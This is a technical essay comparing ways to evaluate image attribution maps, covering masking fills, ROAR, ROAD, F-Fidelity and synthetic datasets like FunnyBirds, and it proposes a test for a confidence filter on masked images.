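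$$(A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

Adding the two gains cancels the random term, which depends heavily on the fill. With a fill that badly disturbs the classifier, $A_{\text{random}}$ might be 0.1. A map could gain at most 0.1 when the most important regions are occluded first, but up to 0.9 when the least important ones are. With a fill that disturbs the classifier less and an $A_{\text{random}}$ of 0.7, the limits would be 0.7 and 0.3, and they sum to 1 whatever the fill.

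Blücher's group compared attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 set-ups, made from five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50. Hiding the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and hiding the least important first produced 23. The measure that combines both orders produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. A later test by Picard and colleagues showed that other fills can still change the ranking.

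Subtracting the two areas removes only what they have in common, and the two occlusion orders can produce quite different artefacts. One replaces the object with fill, while the other leaves the object surrounded by fill. Agreement between set-ups also doesn't prove accuracy, since all 40 could share an error.

In the same experiment, Blücher's group checked whether the classifier's output on randomly masked images could predict how closely a set-up's ranking would match the most common one. For the most-important-first order, the correlation was 0.79 for the probability of the original class and 0.59 for confidence. For the opposite order, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.11, the latter within the range they found by sorting the set-ups at random. They explain that confidence can rise again when a fill introduces evidence for another class. This suggests that a confidence filter may work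 poorly, although the comparison used averages over whole set-ups and so doesn't show how well confidence sorts individual masked images.

They also found that maps do best when the test uses the same fill as the map. In a test that filled regions from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with that fill and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. The best other method scored 0.35. A filter probably has a smaller effect than a change of method, so a 0.07 difference caused by the choice of fill could easily hide it.

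Anyone testing a filter should therefore choose several fills in advance and report all the results, because a single choice can mislead. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits, and replacing a noise fill with blur moved one method from last place to first. They recommend ranking methods across many reasonable settings.

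### Retraining the classifier

Another approach is to train the classifier on masked images, so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the result. If the new network's accuracy is low, the highest-scoring pixels contained information that the remaining pixels can't replace.

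An experiment on artificial data showed the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and the ranking deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone. On photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

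A later paper, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the retrained network can infer the class from the shape of the holes, so a good map can get a bad score. A network given only the masks classified CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The paper's alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), disguises the holes by neighbour averaging and skips the retraining. With ROAD, the rankings of attribution methods agreed more closely between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first, with a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.01. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. But, like an inpainter, the ROAD fill may restore some of the evidence.

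*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identified a second information leak in ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores but leaves those with strongly negative ones. The negative pixels often lie on the object, because a feature that two classes share can count against one of them, and a retrained network can learn to use them. The paper proposes keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead and retraining only the last layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

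Their main evidence is that this version ranks Integrated Gradients above two simpler methods, as they expected from theory. But Integrated Gradients compares the image with a reference image, and the test used that same reference as its fill. Blücher's group found that a matching fill improves the score, so the match may partly explain the result.

ROAR is also impractical for testing a filter on RISE. At 8,000 masks per image, making maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about ten billion runs of the classifier, before any retraining.

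### Fine-tuning with F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the classifier once, on images with random masks that hide at most a share $\beta$ of the pixels. These masks don't depend on any attribution map, so the network can't learn to read the class from their shape. The test then hides a random selection of the pixels that the map marks as important. If the map marks $s$ of the image's $d$ pixels and the test is set to hide a share $\alpha$ of them, the number hidden is

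$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta d)$$

Suppose a map marks 20,000 pixels of a 224×224 image. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the test would hide 10,000 of them, but setting $\beta$ to 0.1 limits it to 5,017, the most pixels hidden in any image during fine-tuning. The score is the drop in accuracy.

In the dog example, a fine-tuned network should no longer mistake the patch in the corner for a crossword. Hiding the corner would then barely change the network's output, so the map that ranks the corner first would correctly get a bad score.

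To check the test, Zheng's group took existing maps and replaced between 0% and 100% of each with noise. A good test should rate the noisier maps as worse. In the table, −1 means that a test ranked them perfectly and +1 that it ranked them in reverse:

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all marked pixels | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
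| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hide a random part, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary test ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost the reverse of the correct order. This reversal fits Wang and Wang's finding that isolated holes do more damage, because Grad-CAM marks smooth areas and adding noise scatters the marked pixels. Hiding only a random part of the marked pixels accounts for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and the ranking there was still imperfect.

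Replacing a fifth of a map with noise is probably a much bigger change than a filter makes, so F-Fidelity may not be sensitive enough to compare filtered and unfiltered maps. The fine-tuned network may also use different image regions from the original network.

### Synthetic images with known relevant regions

With computer-generated images, researchers can know in advance which regions matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of simple shapes on a grey surface, each with several questions, such as what colour an object is. The correct answer depends on particular objects, and the dataset marks their pixels. The paper's two scores measure how much of the map's total attribution falls on those pixels and how many of the highest-scoring pixels are among them. The test does not modify the images, so it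 adds no artefacts of its own.

The marked pixels show where the answer is, but the network may have relied on other pixels. The experiments also concentrate on methods that don't need masked copies of the image, so they don't cover occlusion, RISE or LIME.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses. They render 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove the beak, they render the scene again without it, so there is no hole to fill. The training images include birds with missing parts, so these birds are in-distribution. They measure a part's importance by how much the class's logit drops when the part is removed, then compare these drops with the map's scores.

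RISE and LIME still make their maps with ordinary fills, which are out of distribution for a network trained on these birds. An artefact can therefore affect the map but not the test, as a fair evaluation of a filter requires.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. LIME often found the right parts but gave them unreliable scores. RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because they are small. The bird images are much simpler than photographs. The test also removes only one part at a time, so it can miss the importance of two parts that can replace each other.

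FunnyBirds can also separate the evidence effect from the artefact effect. When a training bird lacks some parts, its label treats every species with the remaining parts as equally likely. If the species are equally common, this is the ideal prediction $v$ for an image in which those parts are hidden. Let $x_r$ be the bird rendered without the parts and $x_m$ the original image with a patch over them. For a well-trained network,

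$$f(x) - f(x_r) \approx \text{evidence effect}, \qquad f(x_r) - f(x_m) \approx \text{artefact effect}$$

This is only approximate, because the patch also covers some of the body and background.

### A test for a confidence filter

FunnyBirds makes it possible to test a confidence filter as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the birds, including those with missing parts but without any patches. Repeat with several random seeds.
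2. For each test image, cover every combination of the five parts with rectangles, using black, grey, blurred and inpainted fills. Render the same bird without those parts.
3. Choose a confidence threshold on separate images and discard the masked copies that fall below it.
4. As a control, discard the same number of copies at random. Match the number of hidden parts too, so that if the filter drops four of the ten copies with two hidden parts, the random filter also drops four of those ten.
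5. Make RISE or LIME maps from all the copies, from those that pass the filter and from many random selections. Compare each map with the part importances measured on the rendered birds.
6. Count how many informative copies the filter discarded, meaning those with a large evidence effect and a small artefact effect.

The confidence filter has helped if its maps are better than both the unfiltered and the randomly filtered maps with most of the fills. If they are better than only the randomly filtered maps, the filter selects copies better than chance, but the user would do better to keep every copy.

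The masks must hide more than one part. Hesse's group drew the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so four visible parts usually identify a bird. Even when the hidden part is the tail, which has the most variants, an average of only 0.15 other species match. With the tail and wings hidden, the average is about 1. Low confidence when only one part is hidden is therefore more likely to come from an artefact or a weakness of the network than from missing evidence. Testing with such masks would make a confidence filter look better than it is.

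The count in the last step matters because a filter can remove artefacts and still be harmful. Here is an invented result for 1,000 masked copies, 400 of which each filter discards:

| Masked copies | Total | Confidence filter discards | Random filter discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted by the fill | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Informative and undistorted | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Neither | 500 | 40 | 200 |

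The confidence filter removes 60% of the distorted copies, compared with 40% for the random filter. But it also removes 80% of the informative copies, which the map depends on.

CLEVR-XAI allows a further check because it pairs the same scene with different questions. A patch over a cube looks the same whether the question is about the cube or a nearby sphere. If the filter discards the occluded image more often when the question is about the cube, it is responding to the missing evidence rather than to the patch's appearance.

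Another useful test would be to train one classifier on bird images with a planted shortcut, such as a background object that always appears next to one species. A filter that simply favours visible birds could do well in the main test and still hide this shortcut.

Researchers have carried out several parts of this design separately. Hesse's group compared RISE and LIME maps with known importances, and Blücher's and Picard's groups compared many fills, but none of them used a filter. Carmichael and Scheirer compared filtered and unfiltered explanations with the features a model really used, but only on tabular data.

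For images, Qiu and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted maps. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE+ improved the Deletion score from 0.411 to 0.354 and the Deletion+ score from 0.256 to 0.192. They report that the advantage of OCCLUSION+ appeared mainly in Deletion+.

None of these results includes a random filter of the same size or a count of the informative masks lost to filtering. The closest comparison to a random filter is the unweighted version of Fang and colleagues' graph test.

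The count would be easiest to do first, because it doesn't require any attribution maps. Each bird has five parts, which gives 31 combinations to hide. The 500 test images in FunnyBirds would therefore take 15,500 classifier runs per fill, about as many as two RISE maps of ResNet-50. The rendered birds would take another 15,500.
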